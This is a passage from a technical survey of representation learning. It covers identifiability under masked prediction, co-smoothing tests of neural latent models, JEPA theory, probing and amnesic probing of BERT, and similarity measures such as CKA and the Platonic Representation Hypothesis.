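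The *residual mode uncertainty* measures how uncertain the mode remains given the visible parts. It is the average of $\beta(1-\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the probability of the first mode given those parts. For two equally common modes, it is 0.25 when nothing is visible and zero when the mode is certain. Cai and Shi prove that the excess risk is roughly proportional to the product of $\mathrm{kl}(w \| \lambda)$ and the residual mode uncertainty averaged over the mask schedule.

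In many datasets, each additional visible part gives more evidence about the mode, so uncertainty about the mode shrinks exponentially as the visible context grows. The excess risk also shrinks exponentially, but the error in the distribution doesn't change. Cai and Shi calculated this for sequences of 1,023 symbols in which each symbol matches its mode about 90% of the time. The true mode weight was 50%, and the model's could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. The highest excess risk among these models was 0.144 nats with no symbols visible and about $4 \times 10^{-173}$ nats with 767 visible.

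Leave-one-out reconstruction uses the smallest possible mask. Any larger mask gives the model less of the input and, on average, leaves at least as much uncertainty about the mode.

In principle, a perfect leave-one-out score would determine the weights in this noisy version. Every sequence has nonzero probability, so we can turn any sequence into any other by changing one symbol at a time. For each pair of successive sequences, the conditional probabilities give the ratio of their probabilities, and multiplying these ratios gives the relative probability of the first and last sequences. But no real training run can distinguish an excess risk of $10^{-173}$ from zero, so the practical question is how large an error is possible when the score is nearly perfect.

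Natural text is probably less extreme. Cai and Shi estimated the uncertainty about whether a passage comes from a collection of code or of prose. This uncertainty fell by a factor of about 183 as the visible context grew from 1 token to 1,024. Between 12 and 256 tokens, it fell roughly in inverse proportion to the context length, which is much slower than exponential decay. These figures come from simple classifiers, though, and a better classifier might identify the source from less context.

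### Which mask schedules repair it

Hiding everything some of the time repairs the problem. Cai and Shi prove that if a schedule does so with probability $\pi_0$, a model with excess risk $\varepsilon$ is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/(2\pi_0)}$ away from the true distribution in total variation. No schedule without full masks can offer a guarantee of this kind for every possible dataset. Their formulas show how often common schedules would hide all of a 512-token passage:

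| Schedule | Probability of hiding all 512 tokens |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 |
| Exactly 75% of tokens | 0 |
| Each token with probability 15% | about $10^{-422}$ |
| Random rate between 0 and 90% | about $10^{-26}$ |
| Random rate between 0 and 100% | 1/513 |

The random masking rate in masked diffusion models therefore has a benefit beyond letting them generate text. Some developers cap the rate to make training steadier, which removes most of that benefit.

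The guarantee also assumes that the loss scores the hidden block as a whole. Most masked models predict each hidden token separately, so a full mask tests only how common each symbol is at each position. The model that treats the two halves as independent would pass this test, because it correctly gives A a probability of 1/2 at every position. A mask that leaves one symbol visible would reveal the error, because the model would still give A a probability of 1/2 throughout the other half of the sequence.

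Masks that leave a few symbols visible can also correct the weights if those symbols leave the mode uncertain. To measure how fast this happens, Cai and Shi trained a model of 63-symbol sequences in which only the weight could change, starting from 40% when the true value was 50%.

| Masks | Predicted steps to halve the error | Observed steps |
|---|---|---|
| Always 31 symbols visible | 1.1 billion | more than 100,000 |
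| 0.3% of masks leave one symbol | 25,700 | 25,900 |
| 3% of masks leave none | 924 | 945 |
| 10% of masks leave one symbol | 770 | 776 |

In the first case, the weight had moved from 40% to 40.0006% after 100,000 steps. A real network learns the contents of the modes at the same time as their weights, so these times are only a guide to the relative strength of the signal.

### Predicting one token or two

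Even when a task determines some of the probabilities, it may not determine the latents behind them. Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Masked prediction tasks* for *hidden Markov models*, which move at random between hidden states and produce one observed token in each. They asked whether the best possible predictor determines the model's probabilities, apart from the names of the states.

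Predicting one token from another is not enough. Let $O$ contain the probability of each token in each state, and let $T$ contain the probabilities of moving between states. In their counterexample, the best prediction of the next token depends only on the product $O T O^\top$. Now choose a small rotation $R$ and replace $O$ with $OR$ and $T$ with $R^\top T R$. Since $R R^\top$ is the identity, the rotations cancel:

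$$(OR)(R^\top T R)(R^\top O^\top) = O T O^\top.$$

With three hidden states, one can choose the rotation so that all the new entries are still valid probabilities. The two models then have different hidden states but make the same predictions. Adding tasks such as predicting backwards or two steps ahead doesn't distinguish them, because the rotations cancel there too.

Predicting two tokens jointly from a third determines the model. The predictions form a three-way table that is a sum of simple products, one for each hidden state. Kruskal's theorem shows that, under conditions these models meet, such a sum can be split in only one way, whereas a two-way table can usually be split in many ways.

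If each state produces a normally distributed measurement instead of a token, predicting one measurement from another is enough to determine the average for each state. This is because the probability of each state is a curved function of the measurement, and the averages can be recovered from the curve's shape. Liu and colleagues assume a perfect predictor with the correct mathematical form, unlimited data and equally common states. For normally distributed measurements, they also assume that all the averages are equally far from zero.

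With leave-one-out reconstruction of three tokens, the model would predict each token from the other two. If every combination of tokens is possible, perfect predictions determine the joint distribution, and therefore the hidden states. As with the modes, however, we can conclude little from this about a predictor that is only nearly perfect.

### Predictions that contradict one another

So far, each model's predictions have followed from a single joint distribution over whole inputs, but a trained masked model's predictions need not. Suppose a model's prediction for the first word of a two-word sentence depends on the second word, but its prediction for the second doesn't depend on the first. No joint distribution can produce both predictions, because if the first word depends on the second, the second must also depend on the first.

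*CONTESTS* (2024) gives an example in which a model assigns the second word a 90% chance of being "yes" and, if it is, assigns the first word a 90% chance of being "yes" too. The probability of two yeses is then 0.81. When the same model starts from the first word, it assigns that word a 10% chance of being "yes" and, if it is, assigns the second word a 10% chance too, which makes the probability of two yeses 0.01.

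*Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (2023) attributes these inconsistencies to the number of predictions. A distribution over sentences of $L$ words from a vocabulary of $V$ has $V^L - 1$ free values. A next-token model has exactly that many, so its predictions always define a single distribution, even before training. Predicting each word from all the others involves $L(V-1)V^{L-1}$ values, about $L$ times as many when the vocabulary is large, and the architecture doesn't ensure that they all fit one distribution.

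Researchers can build a joint distribution from a masked model's predictions, but that distribution may not match the model. *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* (2023) notes that multiplying the predictions for several hidden words treats those words as independent. Another common method combines the predictions into a score for the whole sentence, but this can change the predictions for single words even when the original predictions were consistent with each other.

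This makes it harder to apply the translatability theorem to masked models, because a model with contradictory predictions has no single set of probabilities that it and another observer could agree on. Mode blindness is a separate problem, since it also affects models whose predictions are consistent.

### Predicting neurons from other neurons

Neuroscientists judge models of brain activity with *co-smoothing*, a test much like leave-one-out reconstruction. They record many neurons at once to infer the circuit's hidden state. The model infers latents from some of the neurons and uses them to predict the activity of the held-out neurons. A score of zero means the model does no better than predicting each neuron's average firing rate.

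Many papers assume that a model with a high score has found the true latents. Dabholkar and Barak (2024), in *When predict can also explain*, tested this on simulated data whose true latents they knew. The data came from a "teacher", a hidden Markov model whose four states followed one another in a slightly noisy cycle. Each simulated neuron had its own probability of firing in each state. They trained 400 "students", hidden Markov models with 4 to 15 states, on the same data.

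All the students had high co-smoothing scores. Dabholkar and Barak compared them with the teacher by regression in both directions. Predicting the teacher's states from a student's worked well every time, and best for the students with the highest scores. Predicting a student's states from the teacher's worked for some students and failed for others, and the score did little to predict which. A student with a high score therefore contained the true states but could also contain extra ones.

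Two students that both contained the teacher's cycle of four states show the difference. The first had ten states but rarely visited the six outside the cycle. The second had only eight, but its sequences often started outside the cycle and joined it later, or left it partway through. Its extra states gave the neurons the same firing probabilities as the states in the cycle, so they did not make the predictions worse.

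The same asymmetry appears in the theory of natural latents, where a mediator may contain much more than the natural latent.

### Why a few examples separate the students

Dabholkar and Barak's remedy is *few-shot co-smoothing*. They freeze the part of the model that infers the latents and train a new decoder on only $k$ trials to predict the activity of another group of neurons. They repeat this with different sets of trials and average the scores.

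A student with extra states has to learn more from the same few trials. Suppose that the teacher stays in one state for two time steps, so a neuron has the same probability of firing at both. A good student pools the two steps and estimates this probability from $2k$ observations. A bad student uses one state for the first step and another for the second, and estimates each probability from only $k$. Both estimates are right on average, but the bad student's vary more. The expected loss from this error is about

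$$\frac{1}{2k} \text{ for the good student and } \frac{1}{k} \text{ for the bad one.}$$

With six trials, the losses are 0.083 and 0.167. With 1,000 trials, they are 0.0005 and 0.001, and the difference between them would be easy to miss. Ordinary co-smoothing hides this difference because it trains its decoder on all the trials.

Among students whose ordinary scores were within 0.001 of the teacher's, those with higher six-trial few-shot scores had fewer extra states unexplained by the teacher. The few-shot score was useful only alongside the ordinary score, which ensured that the true states were present.

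Dabholkar and Barak then studied recordings from monkeys performing a maze task. They trained many versions of two leading models, LFADS and STNDT, and kept those with high co-smoothing scores. They had no teacher to compare these models with, so they predicted each model's latents from those of every other model. They reasoned that all good models contain the true latents, but each adds different extra latents. The model whose latents the others predict best should therefore have the fewest extra ones.

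For both kinds of model, those with higher few-shot scores with 128 trials tended to have latents that the other models could predict better. Ordinary co-smoothing scores showed no such relationship. For example, the STNDT models whose latents the others predicted best and worst had almost identical co-smoothing scores of about 0.35.

The test on real data used only one dataset, and Dabholkar and Barak chose the number of trials and the decoder's settings so that the scores would separate the models. The comparison also works only if the models differ in what they encode beyond the true latents. If they all encoded the same artifact of the recording equipment, the artifact in each model could be predicted from the others, and it would be mistaken for part of the true latents.

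### When two training runs agree

Some results from 2026 are more encouraging. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) distinguish two properties that earlier work often treated as one. *Statistical identifiability* means repeated training gives the same representation, up to a simple change such as a rotation. *Structural identifiability* means the representation also matches the latents that generated the data.

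Their first theorem covers masked autoencoders. With squared error, the best prediction of a hidden patch is its average given the visible patches, so all perfectly trained models produce the same output. The theorem also assumes that the decoder roughly preserves distances, so that two representations are about as far apart as the outputs they produce. The shared outputs then determine the distances between representations, which determine their arrangement up to a rotation, reflection or shift.

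If the decoder stretches or shrinks distances by a factor of at most $1 + L$, the representations from two training runs can differ by at most a constant times $\sqrt{2L + L^2}$. At $L = 0.01$, the square root is about 0.14, so the decoder has to preserve distances very well for the bound to be small.

In practice, the representations agreed fairly well. For one pair of masked autoencoders, they still differed after the best rotation by an average of 11% of the width of the representation space. Allowing any linear transformation reduced this error to 3.6%, which means stretching accounted for much of the remaining difference.

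Nelson and colleagues need much stronger assumptions to show that the representation also matches the true latents. The latents must be independent and not normally distributed, the process that turns them into data must nearly preserve distances, and the model must reconstruct its input perfectly. A masked autoencoder usually can't meet the last condition, because the visible patches don't fully determine the hidden ones.

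Training runs can also agree on a representation that contains artifacts. Nelson and colleagues examined a masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells, whose representation mixed biological differences with differences between experimental batches. They applied *independent component analysis* (ICA), which rotates the representation to make its coordinates as independent as possible. They then tested how well a classifier could detect whether a gene had been disrupted in plates of cells it had not seen. For the gene MTOR, the score rose from 0.663 to 0.705, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Putting the coordinates on the same scale accounted for 0.027 of the gain. The rotation made the batch effects easier to ignore but did not remove them.

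### What latent prediction can identify

Accurate latent prediction does not determine a unique representation. *SJEPA* (2026) proves that any reversible recoding of a representation allows equally good predictions if the predictor is changed to match. For example, a model could store the cube of an object's position instead of the position itself. *Social-JEPA* (2026) makes the same point about linear changes. Any method that recovers the true latents must therefore rely on something in addition to prediction.

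Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, show what such help can achieve. LeJEPA is a training method that gives two related observations, such as neighbouring video frames, similar representations. It also requires the representations as a whole to follow a standard normal distribution. The theorem assumes that the true latents $z$ are independent and normally distributed, and that they change between the two observations according to

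$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is fresh normal noise and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two. The best possible representation is then the true latents themselves, up to a rotation or reflection.

The proof splits each learned feature into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. A part of degree $d$ has a correlation of $\rho^d$ between the two observations. If $\rho$ is 0.9, the correlation is 0.9 for the linear part, 0.81 for the quadratic part and 0.73 for the cubic part. Any nonlinear part therefore makes the two representations less alike, so the best solution is linear.

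Both requirements are necessary. Requiring a normal distribution rules out storing the cube of a position, because the cube of a normal variable is not normal. Only the comparison between observations rules out distortions that leave the distribution unchanged, such as twisting the space into a spiral.

In simulations that met the assumptions, the method recovered up to 1,024 latents almost perfectly. Klindt and colleagues also tested it on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles at random from a normal distribution, the angles explained 95% of the variance in the representation. When a trained controller moved the arm towards targets instead, the angles never explained more than 50%.

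One of these runs, with frames eight steps apart, resembles the student models. A linear regression recovered the two joint angles from the representation with scores of 0.80 and 0.78, but the angles explained only half of the representation. Because the regression was linear, the other half could be a nonlinear function of the angles rather than extra content.

Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among the kinds of data they consider, the guarantee holds only for normally distributed latents. Later papers relax or qualify this result. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) does not fix the overall distribution of the latents but requires the prediction errors to be normal. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) points out that many quantities, such as joint angles and viewing directions, wrap around. Forcing them into a normal distribution can distort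 them, so the designer should choose a target distribution whose shape matches the quantity.

Even when the theorem applies, it identifies the latents only as a group. *DSReg* (2026) notes that each number in the representation may still mix several true latents, such as tissue thickness and camera exposure. *SplitJEPA* (2026) separates groups of latents using additional pairs of observations in which one group stays the same, but this depends on someone choosing pairs that share the right latents. Klindt and colleagues also assume the representation has exactly as many dimensions as there are latents, a number designers rarely know.

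### What a good score licenses

A perfect leave-one-out score guarantees that the representation the model predicts from determines any feature we can work out both from the hidden part and from the visible ones, like the colour of the red bicycle. To predict perfectly, the model must rule out every other value of that feature, which it can't do if the representation leaves the value open. This is why Dabholkar and Barak could find the teacher's states in every student.

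The guarantee applies equally to shared artifacts, such as a scanner's tint. It does not cover anything confined to the hidden part or limit what else the representation contains. For example, Balestriero and LeCun's autoencoders differed widely in classification accuracy at the same reconstruction error.

Real models are not perfect, and we usually can't tell how close to perfect they are, because nobody knows the best possible loss for natural text or photographs. A small average loss can also hide a large error in rare cases. If a feature matters for one prediction in 10,000, and ignoring it adds one nat of loss each time, the average loss rises by only 0.0001 nats.

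A researcher who wants to make a stronger claim can therefore test the same model in other ways. Hiding nearly all of the input tests how well the model has learned how common each kind of input is, and training a new decoder on a few examples can reveal unnecessary states. Neither test shows whether people would recognise the features that remain. The guarantee also covers only which information is present, not whether a simple probe could read it.

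## What probes show about masked models

The smaller BERT model represents each token as 768 unlabeled numbers. Researchers use probes to look for features such as "noun" or "plural" among them, because even a perfect reconstruction score would not show where those features lie.

### How a linear probe works

Suppose we want to know whether the representation distinguishes parts of speech. We take sentences in which linguists have tagged every word, run them through the model, and record the representation $h$ of each word. A linear probe then gives tag $k$ the probability

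$$p(k \mid h) = \frac{e^{a_k \cdot h + b_k}}{\sum_j e^{a_j \cdot h + b_j}},$$

where $a_k$ is a list of 768 weights and $b_k$ is one more number. Training adjusts these values to lower the log loss on the true tags and leaves the model itself unchanged. With 45 tags, the probe has 34,605 values to learn. We then test it on new sentences.

A high score means weighted sums of the 768 numbers are enough to tell the tags apart, but the information may still be present when the score is low. For example, if the model encoded a feature by whether two of its numbers have the same sign, no weighted sum could recover it, but a probe with a hidden layer could.

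Larger probes have the opposite problem, because a large enough probe with enough labelled data can learn any task from a representation that preserves the whole input (Hewitt and Liang, 2019, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*). Its accuracy is then weak evidence about the model. The model may also never use the information that a probe finds, whatever the probe's size. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* accepts that a probe tests only whether the model encodes a property in a form that this probe can extract.

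### Syntax trees in BERT

In the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food", the chef is out of food, even though the words "the store was out of food" appear in sequence. A *dependency tree* shows this by linking each word to the word it depends on. Here, "was" is one step from "chef" and four from "store". Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether the representations of BERT and an older model, ELMo, reflect these distances.

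Their probe is a single matrix $B$. For two words with representations $h_i$ and $h_j$, it predicts that the number of steps between them is

$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2.$$

They fitted $B$ to sentences that linguists had already parsed. For each new sentence, they joined the words into the tree with the smallest total predicted distance and counted how many links matched the linguists' tree.

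| Representation | Correct links (%) |
|---|---|
| BERT-Large, layer 15 | 82.5 |
| BERT-Base, layer 7 | 79.8 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 |
| ELMo's word vectors after an untrained network | 59.8 |
| No model: each word linked to the next | 48.9 |

The untrained network has the same capacity as ELMo's first layer, so training accounts for only about 17 points of ELMo's score. ELMo learned by predicting the next word in each direction, so a model doesn't need masked training to encode these trees. The trees can also be recovered from relatively few dimensions, since reducing the representation to 64 or 128 dimensions before measuring distances worked as well as using all of it.

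The score depends on the probe's design as well as on the model. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) compared the structural probe with a simple parser of the same size, trained on the same kind of representation. The parser scored 11.1 points higher at finding links in English, but the structural probe did better on a second measure.

Another method, perturbed masking, needs no trained probe. It hides one word, then a second as well, and measures how much BERT's representation of the first changes. Researchers can build a tree from these effects without giving the method any human grammar. Buder-Gröndahl (2024) writes in *What does Parameter-free Probing Really Uncover?* that it is unclear how such structures relate to the grammars linguists use.

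### Random labels and code lengths

*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) notes that a part-of-speech probe may simply memorise that "walk" is a verb. The probe would then label "walk" as a verb even in "a long walk", where it is a noun. To measure how easily a probe can memorise words, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising the one given to each word. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

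A linear probe on ELMo scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The larger probe was hardly better at the real task but much better at memorising the random tags. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units barely changed the real score, at 97.2%, and lowered the random one to 80.6%.

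The control has weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a lookup table solves the random task, whereas a real word's tag can vary between sentences. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the probe read an untrained model. This accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe. Selectivity is still used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents it as a baseline for probes.

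Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. In their setup, a sender has the representations and the tags, and a receiver has only the representations. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the tags without compression. Both then train the same probe on those tags and use its predictions to compress the next batch, retraining after each batch. The total number of bits is low if the probe learns the tags from few examples. Few-shot co-smoothing, which Dabholkar and Barak used to detect unnecessary states, uses a similar idea.

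For ELMo's first layer, a large probe reached 97.5% accuracy on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, but the real tags took 96 kilobits to send and the random ones took 515. In the layer below, where a word's representation doesn't depend on its context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags, at 96.3% compared with 93.7% for the real ones. The random tags still took 302 kilobits to send, while the real tags took 173.

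*The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) measured code lengths for phrase structure in versions of an encoder called CoVe. Better versions, meaning those with lower losses, tended to have shorter codes, but versions with losses between 1.9 and 2.5 had indistinguishable code lengths.

### Removing a property from BERT

Grammar that a probe can read may have no effect on the model's predictions. Probes can recover syntax from BERT's representations, but *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) describes a test in which BERT's predictions stayed the same after researchers shuffled the words or deleted subjects and objects. Shuffling the words had a far larger effect on the multilingual models discussed earlier, so the result may depend on the model and the sentences.

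Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested the use of a property directly. They removed it from BERT's representation and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting hidden words:

1. Hide a word and take BERT's final representation at that position.
2. Train a linear probe to read the property from this representation.
3. Remove the directions that the probe relies on, so that its weighted sums no longer carry any information.
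4. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until the probe does no better than always guessing the commonest label.
5. Pass the result to BERT's word-prediction layer and count the correct words.

Removing any directions can make BERT's predictions worse, so the study also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any removal, BERT correctly predicted 57.0% of the hidden words in the data for the first three properties below and 57.7% in the data for the others. "Coarse" parts of speech are categories such as noun and verb, and "fine" ones divide these further. All figures below are percentages.

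| Property | Commonest label | Probe accuracy | Words restored after removing the property | Words restored after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency | 11.4 | 71.2 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Fine part of speech | 13.2 | 78.3 | 6.0 | 24.7 |
| Coarse part of speech | 31.8 | 84.4 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
| Named entity | 86.1 | 90.7 | 48.4 | 56.9 |
| Start of phrase | 59.3 | 85.5 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
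| End of phrase | 58.5 | 83.2 | 56.2 | 57.3 |

Removing part-of-speech or named-entity information did clearly more damage than removing random directions, so both mattered. Phrase boundaries hardly mattered at this layer, although the probe could detect them well. The result for dependencies is uninformative because the procedure removed 820 directions from a space of only 768 dimensions, which left nothing after either the targeted or the random removal.

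Removing information about coarse parts of speech reduced BERT's accuracy most on function words. Accuracy fell from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners such as "the" and from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. In some sentences, BERT's predictions changed from "and", "of" and "a" to "rotate", "say" and "final".

Elazar and colleagues concluded that probe accuracy does not predict a property's importance to the model. When they left the words visible, they found no significant rank correlation between the two (p = 0.871). But raw accuracy can mislead, because a probe that never labels anything as a named entity is right 86% of the time. If we subtract the share of the most common label from each probe score in the table, the rank correlation with the damage from removing the property is about 0.71. Six properties are too few to establish a correlation, and removing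 those with more labels also removed more directions. Some properties also don't fit the pattern. Probe accuracy exceeded the share of the most common label by about 25 points for phrase boundaries, but removing them lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.8 to 1.5 points. For named entities, the probe's margin was less than 5 points, but removing them lowered the model's accuracy by 9.

The layer where a property is easiest to read can also differ from the layer where it matters most. When the word was hidden, probes read coarse parts of speech accurately only towards the end of BERT's 12 layers, but removing that information did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12. Phrase boundaries mattered most in the middle layers, so BERT may use them before the final layer.

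The original removal method removed more than it needed to. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the first three properties. With the original method, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones for two of them, dependencies and fine parts of speech. They then tried mean projection. For each label, this removes only the direction from the average representation of words without the label to the average for words with it. For dependencies, it removed 41 directions instead of 738.

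Using mean projection to remove information about dependencies lowered BERT's accuracy on hidden words from 57.0% to 44.6%. Removing fine-grained parts of speech lowered it to 34.2%, and removing coarse ones lowered it to 48.6%. Removing equally many random directions left it above 56% every time. LEACE, which provably removes everything a linear probe could detect, lowered accuracy somewhat less. BERT therefore uses all three properties, but much less than the first experiment suggested. These figures come from single runs, and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not obtain the data to repeat the tests on phrase boundaries and named entities. None of the methods removes information that only a nonlinear probe could detect.

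### A dataset with known objects

With natural text, nobody knows which latents a model ought to find. *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers* (Ferry, Ching and Kawai, 2023) avoids this problem by using an invented dataset. Each input is a small board of cells, each containing one of 20 symbols. Ten symbols are background, and the other ten make up objects, which are fixed patterns of nine symbols. The same symbol can occur in several objects, so one cell alone may not reveal which object it belongs to. Ferry, Ching and Kawai trained three-layer transformers, which represent each cell with 64 numbers, to fill in the hidden cells.

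To find out whether the network represented objects, Ferry and colleagues compared its representations of different cells. In the last attention layer, where the network combines information from across the board, the representations of different symbols from the same object had become more similar, while those of identical symbols from different objects had become less similar. A linear probe could identify which object a cell belonged to. A probe trained on visible cells also worked perfectly on hidden ones at the attention stages. For objects that came in two variants, a probe trained on only one variant also identified the other.

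They then gave the network two boards, one with object A and one with object B, hid the same cell in each, and swapped part of the hidden cell's representation between them. If the swapped part encodes the object, the network should fill the gap in A with the symbol that belongs in B. In two examples just after the last attention layer, this happened when they swapped the 10 to 20 numbers most informative about the object, compared with about 40 numbers chosen at random. Swapping along directions that combine many numbers was more precise, and a single direction often changed the answer. The swap also worked, a little less strongly, with an average representation of object B, so it probably had not merely copied the missing symbol.

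A probe could read the object almost perfectly after the first attention layer, but changing one cell there had much less effect than changing it later. Changing all the cells of the object at once had a larger effect, so the later layers had probably used the unchanged cells to correct the single change. An intervention may therefore fail even when the network uses the information. In other cases, the network seems not to have used information that probes could read. Some boards contained composite objects made from several simpler ones, and probes could read these composites at late stages where swapping them had little or no effect.

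The mask affected whether the network learned the composites. When the program hid scattered cells, the network did not develop a linearly readable representation of the composites, presumably because it could restore each cell from the simple object around it. When the program also hid whole simple objects, the network had to use the composites to reconstruct them, and the representation appeared. This agrees with the theory of Kong and colleagues, in which the mask determines which latents the model learns.

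### When the metric is wrong

When researchers know the true latents, as Ferry and colleagues did, they often use a single score to summarise how well a representation recovers them. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested the standard metrics on artificial representations with known contents and found that every metric failed in at least one common setting.

One popular metric, the *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC), pairs each true latent with one number in the representation and averages the correlations. With half as many numbers in the representation as samples, it gave a score of 0.83 to pure noise. If there are few samples, some random numbers will correlate with a latent by chance, and the metric selects the best matches. For $m$ random numbers and $n$ samples, the expected score grows roughly as

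$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \log m}{n}}.$$

The same metric can also give a low score to latents that are fully present. For example, a representation might store an angle as its sine and cosine. Together they determine the angle, but MCC can use only one of them, and neither correlates perfectly with the angle. In tests of this kind, the MCC score fell from about 0.85 with two numbers per latent to about 0.65 with ten, although every latent was fully recoverable.

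The regression score $R^2$ measures how much of the variation in the latents a fitted model explains. It stayed near zero for noise, but it can fail when one latent depends on several others. For example, if a representation of an electrical circuit includes the current and the resistance, it also determines the voltage, which is their product. If the regression doesn't capture this product, the score wrongly indicates that the voltage was lost. Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting the score of a random representation alongside the real one. They did not test how often these errors occur with trained models.

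### Masked and next-token models of equal size

A fair comparison of training objectives requires models of the same size trained on the same data. In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) trained 38 models with 210 million to 1 billion parameters, by default on 100 billion tokens. After fine-tuning, the masked models were generally better at classifying sentences and answering questions. The next-token models were as good as the masked models at labelling individual words, for example as names of people or places, and were clearly better at 610 million parameters. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues suggest that such labels depend less on context from both sides, but they did not test this.

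The next-token models also learned faster at first, leading on classification and question answering for about the first 10,000 of 42,000 training steps. One possible reason is that a next-token model learns from every token, while a masked model learns only from the hidden ones. *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?* (2026) treats this difference as inherent to the two objectives. With 40% of the tokens hidden, a masked model is scored on about 40 billion predictions for every 100 billion tokens. For a fixed amount of training, next-token prediction followed by masked prediction worked better than masked prediction alone.

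These scores come from fine-tuned models, so they measure what a model can learn from labels as well as what its representation already contained. The scores for the masked autoencoder and I-JEPA on frozen image representations are closer to probe results and have the same limits as probes. I-JEPA's higher ImageNet score, for example, shows that a linear classifier can separate the classes more easily, but not that I-JEPA uses those classes to make its predictions.

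### What probing supports

Amnesic probing gives some support to the view that reconstruction finds shared concepts. BERT predicts hidden words less well without information about parts of speech, which linguists defined long before BERT existed. But its predictions worsened most on words such as "and" and "the", whose positions are highly regular in any English text. The result is therefore explained equally well by the view that a model learns whatever its dataset makes predictable. Probing also needs labels from people, so it can confirm that a model encodes a human concept but can't identify features that nobody has a label for.

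The objects in Ferry and colleagues' boards are nearly natural latents. The object, its position and the background determine every cell, and we can usually still identify the object when one cell is missing. The network found and used these latents, as the theory of natural latents would lead us to hope. But the objects were random patterns that existed only in that dataset, so the network also learned exactly what the dataset made predictable. Separating these two views would require data in which a human concept and an artifact compete.

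The composite objects are better evidence that the designer's choices determine what a network learns, because changing the mask changed whether the network learned them from the same kind of boards. That evidence comes from three-layer networks and a dataset with at most a few dozen patterns, and no probing result here shows the same effect for a human concept in a large model.

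## Does similarity between models, or with humans, show shared concepts?

Unlike a probe, a representational similarity score needs no labels, only two systems that have processed the same or matching inputs.

### Two measures on five objects

Suppose three models each represent five objects by a single number:

| Object | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | 0 | 23 |
| Wolf | 1 | 3 | 22 |
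| Cat | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 10 | 10 | 32 |
| Truck | 11 | 11 | 33 |

*Nearest-neighbour overlap* is the fraction of an object's $k$ nearest neighbours that two models share, averaged over all objects. With $k = 1$, the dog's nearest neighbour is the wolf in model A but the cat in model B. Only the car and the truck have the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the overlap between A and B is 2/5, or 0.4. All five objects have the same nearest neighbour in A and C, so the overlap between those models is 1.

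*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares the whole layout. For each model, we subtract the average position and then multiply the results for every pair of objects. This gives a table $K$, in which a pair has a positive entry if both objects are on the same side of the average. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K^A_{ij} K^B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} (K^A_{ij})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} (K^B_{ij})^2}}.$$

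With one number per object, CKA equals the squared correlation between the two models' positions. The centred positions are (−5, −4, −2, 5, 6) in A and (−5, −2, −4, 5, 6) in B, so their CKA is $(102/106)^2$, or 0.93. For A and C it is only 0.32, because C places the cat far from everything else.

Models A and B thus agree on the broad layout but disagree on the animals' neighbours. A and C have different layouts, though they agree on every neighbour. Real representations have hundreds of numbers per input, so the entries of $K$ are dot products.

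### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they have different objectives, training data and kinds of input. The title refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects, and the paper treats images and texts as shadows of the same world.

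Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models on photographs of places. Models that did well on more tasks had more nearest neighbours in common. They then compared vision models with language models, using images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each of 1,024 image-caption pairs, they counted how many of the ten images nearest to the image belonged to the ten captions nearest to the caption. Language models that predicted text better overlapped more with vision models. The overlap reached about 0.16, an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with 0.1 out of ten by chance. They left open whether 0.16 indicates weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

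Abdou and colleagues found that text models such as BERT, which is trained to predict masked words, place colour words at distances that closely match how people perceive the colours. Huh and colleagues later recovered roughly the same arrangement from how often colours occur near one another in photographs.

They expect convergence partly because few representations work well for many tasks at once. They count masked autoencoders as training on many tasks, since each random mask creates a new reconstruction task. Larger models should also come closer to the best solution, and deep networks tend to learn simple solutions among those that fit the data.

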